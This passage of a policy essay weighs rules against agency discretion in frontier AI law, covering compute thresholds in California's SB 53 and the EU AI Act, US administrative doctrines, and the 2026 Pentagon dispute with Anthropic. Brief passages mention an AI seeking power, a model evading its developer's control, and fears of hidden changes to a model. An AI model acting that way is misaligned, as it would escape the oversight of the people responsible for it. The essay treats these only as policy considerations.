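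The formula leaves out ordinary downsides, including the benefits people lose while waiting. If the AI catastrophe would kill everyone, and each year of delay subtracts the 0.7 percentage points that Barnett estimated, the two-point advantage in the starting case would disappear after about three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would occur, so estimates of the risk are personal judgements that can differ by a factor of ten or more. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Such calculations also leave out the principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies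 that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

They are right that nobody can fill in the table with enough confidence to settle the matter. But a legislator who votes against control is also judging that *r* × *s* is smaller than *a*, or that freedom matters more than the difference. The formula helps show what evidence would change somebody's mind. AISI's tests and METR's reviews are mainly evidence about *r*, the lag of open-weight models is evidence about *s*, and the way officials use their existing powers is evidence about *a*. The formula also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for robust policies. A duty to report dangerous incidents gives officials little power to abuse, so it can be worthwhile even if it prevents only a small share of a small risk.

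### Ball's case for waiting, and how it changed

People who expect AI to transform the world usually want more regulation than people who do not. Dean Ball was an exception. In an interview published in December 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on global problems, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% but thought it was too early for broad AI regulation.

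Part of the reason was that he thought a model was unlikely to go rogue and attack humanity. He argued that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses, so an AI seeking power would do better to create economic value than to use violence. This argument depends on people having something to offer in exchange. But Ball also feared that AI might do nearly all mental work better than people. In that case, an AI seeking power would have less to gain from trading with them.

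His stronger argument was that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices become hard to reverse. For example, widely available open-weight models might prevent a few companies from becoming dangerously powerful, or they might turn out to be terrible, and he did not think anyone knew enough to say. A law that suppressed them too early could help create the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent. He was also unsure how future models would learn. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Ball thought a model that keeps changing its own weights as it works would need quite different rules from one that only reads very long inputs. In the formula's terms, he expected premature rules to have a low *s*, because they would address the wrong problem, and a high *a*, because they would be hard to undo.

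Ball supported acting early on transparency duties, whistleblower protection, and specific defences against biological and cyber attacks, because these would help in almost any future. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported the less strict SB 53 in 2025, after new "reasoning" models impressed him. He also said that government is best placed to deal with very unlikely catastrophes, since markets and insurance may not handle them efficiently. But he rejected trying to guarantee that every malicious developer is stopped, which he said would require massive intrusion into private life.

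His call for guardrails in 2026 was therefore a smaller change than his former allies suggested, because he had already accepted a role for government in preventing rare disasters. But he no longer thought waiting would keep the options open, since national security officials might take control of the technology first. Informal control can create path dependency too, because officials used to deciding which models may be released have little reason to ask for a law that restrains them.

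## Statutory rules or agency discretion

Congress could restrain those officials by writing fixed rules into the statute, such as a list of tests that a model must pass, or by letting an agency judge each model and controlling how the agency does so. Libertarians and liberals mostly prefer fixed rules, which leave an official less room to favour or punish anyone. Supporters of expert oversight reply that AI changes too fast for legislators to write rules that stay useful.

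### Law that people can plan around

Hayek wanted the state to fix its rules in advance so that people could plan around them. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he compared such rules to the rules of the road, which tell drivers how to behave at a junction but not where to go. The people who write those rules do not know who will use the road or why. In later work that Dickinson quotes, Hayek asked for rules that are "independent of purpose" and apply to an unknown number of people.

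Legislators who cannot tell whom a rule will affect have little reason to write it to favour their friends. Frontier AI law offers much less of this protection because the five or so companies it would cover are well known. Even a threshold written in general terms can single out one firm if only that firm has trained a model large enough to meet it. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek accepted laws for particular groups as long as majorities both inside and outside the group would favour the distinction. A threshold that most frontier developers and most of the public supported would pass this test, but one that smaller developers had designed to slow down the leader would not.

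Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, reached similar conclusions in *The Morality of Law* (1964) through the story of King Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides each case without rules, keeps his rules secret, applies them to things people have already done, and writes them so badly that nobody understands them. Some of his rules contradict each other, some demand the impossible, and some change so often that nobody can keep up. Finally, his officials ignore the rules he has published. Fuller thought that a government that failed completely in any one of these ways would have no legal system.

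An AI agency could easily repeat several of Rex's mistakes. It would be keeping its rules secret if it banned a model under criteria that only officials had seen, and it would come close to punishing past conduct if it added a test after a developer had finished training. Fuller's demands also conflict here. A law about frontier models has to change often to stay relevant, but developers cannot plan around a law that changes every few months.

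Hayek thought one could trace the decline of the rule of law through the spread of vague terms such as "fair" and "reasonable". But Fuller thought such terms could be clear enough when the people concerned already shared an understanding of them, as merchants do of fair dealing. AI developers have no such shared understanding of "unacceptable risk", so Fuller's argument gives little support to that phrase. It gives more support to a duty to take reasonable care of a model file, because security engineers already agree on much of what careful practice involves.

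Neither of them rejected discretion completely. Hayek accepted that an agency might have to use its judgement when dealing with private citizens, but he wanted an independent court to be able to review the substance of its decision as well as the procedure.

### What rules and standards cost

Louis Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, treated the choice as a practical one in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguished rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. A legislature or agency does that work for a rule before anyone acts, while a judge or official does it for a standard afterwards, one case at a time.

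A rule therefore costs more to write, since its authors must study every situation it covers, including some that never arise. A standard costs more to apply, because each firm pays lawyers to predict what it will mean, and then somebody has to decide. So a rule is the better investment when many similar cases will come up, and a standard is better when cases are rare and unlike one another. Once the cost of mistakes is included, a rule is cheaper when:

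*W* < *n* × (*A* − *E*)

Here *W* is the extra cost of writing the rule, *n* is the number of cases before the rule goes out of date, and *A* is the saving each time somebody applies it. *E* is the extra cost of mistakes per case under the rule, which is negative if mistakes cost more under the standard. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Releases a year | *W* | *A* | *E* | Releases before the rule pays for itself |
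|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine AI products | 5,000 | $18m | $50,000 | $10,000 | 450 (about a month) |
| Frontier models, rule as accurate as officials | 10 | $18m | $1.5m | $0 | 12 (about 14 months) |
| Frontier models, rule a little less accurate | 10 | $18m | $1.5m | $0.5m | 18 (about 22 months) |
| Frontier models, rule much less accurate | 10 | $18m | $1.5m | $2m | Never |

The rule is clearly better for routine products, even though it leads to slightly more mistakes. For frontier models, it is worthwhile only if it stays useful for more than a year, and few tests of frontier models have lasted that long.

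The table leaves out disasters, which change the calculation. Suppose that releasing the wrong model could do $100 billion of damage, and that once in 10,000 releases a fixed rule would let through such a model when a careful official would have blocked it. This adds $10 million to *E*, far more than the rule could ever save. But officials can also make mistakes or abuse their power for political ends. If an agency with wide discretion wrongly blocked one model in 20, and each was worth $1 billion to its users, the standard would cost users an average of $50 million per release, and a rule would be cheaper even if it were very expensive to write. For frontier models, therefore, the cost of drafting hardly matters. The choice depends on whether rules or official discretion would do more harm, which libertarians and safety advocates already dispute.

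Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed the law should be. A rule can contain fifty exceptions, so it need not be as crude as people complain, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. A standard can turn into something like a rule over time if whoever applies it publishes reasons that later cases follow. That would be slow for frontier AI, with ten releases a year and each model different from the last.

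One law can combine fixed rules with agency discretion. Fixed rules suit repetitive duties, such as reporting an incident within 15 days or keeping test records, which make up much of what an AI law requires of companies. Decisions about whether a particular new model is too dangerous to release are rare and differ each time. Kaplow's analysis favours discretion for these decisions, unless political abuse is common enough to outweigh the better judgement that discretion allows.

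### Compute thresholds in California and Europe

A law must also say which models it covers. California's SB 53 uses a pure rule, covering any general-purpose model that its developer trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), adds that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by moving work to a later stage of training. A firm can calculate in advance whether a model will be covered. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would pass the threshold in about 29 days.

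The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold. If so, SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company but not several of its most capable models.

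Fixed computing thresholds become outdated mainly because algorithms improve. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. Europe's lower threshold has had the opposite problem, as Epoch AI found that it covered models that were no longer at the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore cover harmless models while missing dangerous ones, which is why Guha and colleagues warned that the criteria for registering AI models may not track risk.

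IT之家 reports that McCandlish also said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach unregulated. A lower threshold might not have been enough to cover it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, shows that losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured.

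Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it cannot be sure because developers usually keep their training figures secret. This secrecy also weakens the main advantage of a numerical rule, since outsiders cannot check whether a firm has exceeded the threshold without seeing its records.

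California's legislators considered letting officials update the threshold. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state body redefine which models the bill covered, starting in 2027, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general change which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents and instead asked the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though only the legislature can change the threshold.

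The same round of amendments removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Those changes weakened the law, but weakening a law is different from limiting officials' discretion, because a legislature could have fixed every definition in the statute and kept the audits.

The European Union presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, but officials can override this presumption in either direction. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and lets the developer argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative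 or after an alert from a panel of scientists. When designating a model, it weighs criteria including the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computing, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

This arrangement should lead to fewer mistakes than California's, because the Commission could add an efficient but dangerous model within weeks. It also gives officials more power over individual companies. Designation brings extra duties, though not a ban. A company that disagrees must wait six months, about as long as a frontier model keeps its lead over open ones, before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must then offer new reasons.

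A better measurement could reduce the need for discretion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developer trains it for particular skills. Better algorithms also lower the loss, so this measure would reflect gains in training efficiency that a count of operations misses. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to hack. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pachocki would have companies stop at each limit until they reached a milestone in understanding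 and monitoring their models, so even with a fixed limit, somebody would still have to judge whether a company had reached the milestone.

### Duties and permissions

In *Floors and Ceilings* (2026), an article whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog, Mingdong He argues that the usual focus on how strict AI law should be obscures a more important question about its form. He calls a definite legal duty a floor and a licensing requirement a ceiling. A company that must publish a safety report, for example, knows what to do and breaks the law only by failing to do it. A licensing requirement gives an agency the power to change a company's legal position even when the company has done nothing wrong.

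The distinction between having a duty and being subject to somebody else's power comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American jurist. It differs from the distinction between rules and standards. A licensing agency could follow a strict rule, such as approving every model that passes a published test, and a duty can be as vague as the duty to take reasonable care.

Mingdong He claims that ceilings are hard to limit by careful drafting, that interest groups want to capture them, that their burden varies with firm size in a way that favours established companies, and that governments rarely loosen them. The claim about capture is plausible because a body that can keep competitors out of a market is worth more to an established firm than one that can only collect reports.

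The claim about firm size has weaker support. Part of his evidence comes from the GDPR, which mostly imposes duties, so if it drove out small firms, floors can favour large companies too. His other evidence, from licensed occupations, fits the argument better. Officials do sometimes relax controls, as they did with the early rules on genetic engineering, though conditions then were unusually good.

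In his article, he accepts that some ceilings are justified and looks for the conditions in the histories of recombinant DNA, drug approval and aviation incident reporting. A trial can reveal a drug's danger before the drug injures thousands of people, whereas aviation investigators can learn from frequent near misses. The comparison suggests, roughly, that a ceiling makes most sense when the first failure could be terrible and a test could detect the danger in advance. Testers can now measure the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks fairly well, but they are much less able to measure loss of control.

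The article sorts proposals into floors, defective floors and ceilings by reading their text, and finds both floors and ceilings in the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's June framework also contains both. An agency that blocks a model because its developer refused to publish a report is enforcing a duty. But the agency could also block a model because an evaluator found a significant risk, even if the developer had complied with the law. That power works like a ceiling, although the developer needs no licence to start.

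### How American law limits agencies

An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Mark and Scher conclude that courts would allow an AI licensing scheme if Congress wrote the statute carefully.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot delegate its power to make laws. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement has been easy to satisfy. The Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935, and it has accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the public interest. A statute that let an agency block models posing an "unacceptable risk" would probably survive, though listing the relevant risks would make it less open to legal challenge.

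The major questions doctrine is a greater obstacle to officials who want to act without a new law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the environmental agency had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants when it pushed companies away from coal and towards gas, wind and solar. The Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing frontier AI would be such a decision.

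They find no such authorisation in existing law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes voluntary technical standards but cannot enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order, is meant to increase the supply of critical goods, so it is a poor basis for restricting the release of software. A new statute would have to clearly cover the measures the agency might take, though it would not have to name each one.

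Even with a statute, courts would no longer defer to the agency's interpretation of ambiguous wording. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Suppose a law covers models that can "carry out" cyberattacks, and the agency applies it to one that only finds flaws in software. A judge would once have asked whether that reading was reasonable, but must now decide whether it is correct. The judge may still give weight to how thorough and consistent the agency has been. Congress can also still grant an agency discretion, but it has to do so explicitly.

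Courts also review whether a decision was arbitrary. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the government had not considered requiring airbags alone. An AI agency that blocked one model and approved another with the same abilities would have to explain why it treated them differently. Judges check the agency's reasoning but do not repeat its tests, so an agency that keeps good records usually wins.

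Procedure may be a bigger problem than any of these doctrines. Before an agency issues a significant rule, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the agency must respond before a final review of up to another 90 days. These steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. In about the same time, AI models in AISI's tests went from their first success against a weakly defended network to defeating AISI's hardest one.

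Agencies can skip the comment period for military matters, or when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. But a court may reject an agency's reason for skipping it, as a federal judge did in blocking the mask requirement on public transport during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from the White House review.

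Dropping those steps would deprive agencies of useful information. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from administrative law, observes that procedures help make up for what decision-makers do not know. A comment period lets a hospital or a small developer tell the agency something it could not have found out alone, which is a modest answer to Hayek's knowledge problem. But Dickinson warns that heavy procedures can increase the discretion they are meant to limit. Agencies that find rulemaking too slow and risky turn to informal guidance and selective enforcement instead, and the public learns less about how they use their discretion.

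National security is a large gap in this system. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual procedural requirements and judicial review. In 2026, officials used those controls against an AI model.

### The case for discretion

Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who is wise but extremely slow. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he expects AI to change beyond recognition in that time. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people cannot easily foresee a technology's effects while it is new, and by the time they can see them, the technology is hard to control. Giving an agency discretion is one way to address this, since the agency can wait for evidence and then act within weeks.

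Discretion also lets an agency use its expertise. When the first signs of a new kind of attack appear, its scientists can design a test that legislators could not have written before the attack was invented.

Fixed rules also encourage evasion. French employers took on many extra duties once they had 50 staff, and economists have found an unusually large number of French firms just below that size. A developer could similarly stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a 10^26 threshold, or train its model on the questions in a published safety test. Officials who can look at the whole situation are harder to fool. The argument is stronger for tests than for compute thresholds, because the capability a developer loses by stopping training early may matter more to it than avoiding the paperwork. But firms can also manipulate officials, by hiring their former colleagues or staying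 on good terms with the president.

Even a highly automatic system may leave room for judgement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI chips that could enforce rules on how their owners use them. The rules would generally be the same for everyone, so whoever set them could not easily use them against one company. But a chip cannot detect everything its owner does, so the paper also considers measures against a particular device or owner, including licences that the chip needs to keep working.

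### Ways to limit discretion

A statute can give officials discretion and still restrict it. The simplest method is to list the risks they may consider, and Amodei would list four. Those risks need precise definitions, because an official might call a model's refusal to obey a loss of control, as Patel fears. SB 53 addresses this by setting a minimum amount of harm for its risks. A model that evades its developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk only if the result could reach the law's minimum for casualties or damage. The law also excludes risks from information a model provides if people can find it elsewhere in much the same form. A federal law could put the same limits on a power to block models.

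A deadline can stop an agency from banning a model by never reaching a decision, but its effect depends on what happens when the agency misses it. If the developer may then release the model, the agency has a reason to hurry, but a shortage of staff could let a dangerous model through. If the model stays off the market, an official who wants to hurt the company can do so by doing nothing. Congress could instead let a court grant one short extension when the agency shows specific evidence of danger. This would be better than either automatic outcome because the agency would have to justify the delay to the court.

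If an agency publishes written reasons for its decisions, people can compare them and see whether it blocked one company's model for an ability that a rival's approved model also has. Other developers can also use the reasons to plan, which gradually makes Kaplow's standard more like a rule. The agency could not publish reasons that describe how to carry out an attack, but a judge could still read them, and the agency could publish its conclusion and the criterion it applied.

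An appeal is useful only if it is quick, because a company that wins after a year may regain the right to release a model that nobody wants any more. The burden of proof matters just as much. Congress could require the government to justify each refusal, and Mark and Scher say the government would have to do so if courts treated a licence as a restraint on speech.

Expiry dates can work for or against officials, depending on what expires. If an emergency order against a model lapses after 30 days, the agency has to return with evidence to keep the model off the market, and the model becomes available again if officials fail to act. If a company's licence lapses after 30 days, the company has to ask for permission again, and the model shuts down if officials fail to act. The proposal for AI chips relies on expiring licences. An authority could in effect revoke a licence by declining to renew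 it, and if the chips needed a licence for any use at all, it could shut them off remotely.

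## How the US government used discretionary power over AI firms in 2026

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so few of those limits applied when federal officials acted against AI companies in 2026. They instead used laws on military purchasing, exports and consumer protection, and at least once they seem to have only made a request. These actions are the best available evidence of how the executive branch uses discretion over AI developers, although all come from one administration and most concern one company.

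### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these terms caused the Pentagon little concern at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

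On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance but dropped most of the others. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

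Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth said, he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

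Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also complained about the company's hostility in the press. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract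 and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to a particular appeals court.

| | 2010 military purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function |
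| Who decided | Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: Lin suspended the designation and the orders in both posts | 8 April: the judges refused to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it said something the First Amendment protects, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

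The government's lawyers argued that it would have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing the contract term even if the company had kept quiet. Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic had imposed the same restrictions for two years while officials praised its work, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The lawyers had also said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk. Lin wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

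Lin also found that Hegseth had broken the 2010 law. The law concerns sabotage by an adversary, which does not include an open disagreement about contract terms. It also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, and Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed none. The Pentagon's own regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The company had no chance to answer the memorandum before the designation took effect. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, but he never withdrew it.

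Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government had already appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the August decision too.

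The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the September decision, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" its product under the 2018 law without any bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely.

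The majority also decided that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. It excused the lack of advance notice because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June. The majority thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the surrounding words in the statute, such as "sabotage", limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That company would be in the same position as the slave in Pettit's example, even if Hegseth never threatened it.

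The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the narrower 2010 law, so the rulings are compatible as interpretations of different statutes. They conflict over the government's motive. Lin's account is more convincing for the sweeping orders of 27 February. Even if the Pentagon rejected a supplier's terms without wanting to punish it, that does not explain why the federal housing finance agency and the government's personnel office also had to stop using Claude. The exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems is easier to explain as a purchasing decision.

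Anthropic's victory is partial. Lin's ruling removes the government-wide ban and the boycott by military contractors, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

### The June order, Fable and GPT-5.6

Trump's executive order of 2 June made testing voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Less than two weeks later, the public had lost access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model. Thierer and Chilson responded on 14 June with their "Sword of Damocles" complaint. They objected to "arbitrary, unexplained deployment of export control authority", as quoted by the R Street Institute.

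Dean Ball described a second case on 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies because the government had asked it to. Ball attributed the withdrawal of Fable to security fears. When Trump signed the order, Ball had argued that it would make approval compulsory in practice, and he now considered this proved. His main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He wrote that even the administration did not seem to know what precautions would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

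The two restrictions had different legal foundations. Export controls are binding and mostly exempt from judicial review. Anthropic could have challenged an export order as unconstitutional, for instance as punishment for its speech, but not under the ordinary administrative law that Lin applied when she called the Pentagon's designation arbitrary.

Because OpenAI could legally refuse the request, the government needed no legal authority to make it, and there was no formal decision to appeal. Courts sometimes act against informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), which Lin cites, the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official for allegedly pressing insurers to cut ties with it because of its views. To bring a similar case, a developer would have to sue officials whose goodwill it needs and show that they had coerced it, which is difficult if it agreed within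 days.

Neither restriction kept such capable models from the public for long. By November, Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. It seems odd that officials restricted GPT-5.6 in June but the public could use Astra five months later, since Astra was far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests. There may be good reasons, such as better safeguards on the newer model or repairs to vulnerable software in the meantime. Other developers can plan around the decision only if officials tell them which reason applied.

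### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News said in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the investigation began in the summer and that the commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

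The FTC's authority comes from a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which Congress enacted in 1938. A practice is deceptive if, for example, a company promises a safeguard that it does not provide. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC cannot withdraw a model by sending a subpoena, and if the company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the subpoena. By early December the FTC had announced no charges.

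This is close to what many libertarians recommend. ICLE, for example, wants agencies to apply existing laws on deception to AI instead of writing new ones. But "unfair" is a broad standard, and the commission chooses whom to investigate. Many of its cases end in settlements, which commonly bind a company for 20 years without a judge deciding whether it broke the law. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

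A company might also doubt the FTC's independence, because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. So far, though, the investigation is weak evidence of abuse. It covers OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and it follows real incidents, including the breach at Hugging Face.

### Whether officials had a real security concern

During the lawsuit, the government's lawyers stopped arguing Michael's most alarming claim, that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. The company had presented evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered nothing to rebut this, and its lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

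That danger is real, since nobody can fully inspect a model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model. In the government's view, Anthropic was different because officials no longer trusted it. They cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to how Claude was used in the operation.

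Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a better argument for its position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he writes that the military faces uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. He accepts that courts may review such decisions and that a company may criticise the government. Commanders need to know whether a tool will work, but that is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to make easier. It doesn't justify telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The government's conduct also suggests that few officials feared sabotage. From April, several agencies discussed using Mythos, and the National Security Agency was already deploying it, according to news reports that Lin cites.

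Officials had firmer grounds for worrying about Fable and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had introduced Mythos in April through a programme for defensive cybersecurity work, so the idea of giving defenders a head start did not come only from the government. A short restriction for that purpose could be sensible. Thierer, Chilson and Ball object that officials did not explain what they feared or what would satisfy them, and this objection applies even if the danger was real.

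### Proof of abuse, unwritten licensing or a missing statute

Libertarians see these events as confirming their predictions. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. He considers limits on that power as urgent as limits on the companies. Nick Gillespie wrote in Reason in June that he expected consumers to suffer most from the new federal controls. He recalled Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that extra rules are easier for a company of Facebook's size to follow. The limited release of GPT-5.6 also resembles Howard's prediction that restrictions would give a few favoured organisations access to abilities that everyone else lacked.

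Lin's findings are strong evidence that officials will use such power against critics. The evidence also supports the prediction that arbitrary power changes other people's behaviour. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it in alarm, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

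The concern extends well beyond libertarians. In the D.C. Circuit, the Cato Institute joined a brief supporting Anthropic with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Ball and Patel signed another, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the Institute for Security and Technology also supported the company.

However, officials did not need an AI regulator to act against Anthropic, so the facts support Londoño's call to limit the government's existing powers more than they support a general case against regulation.

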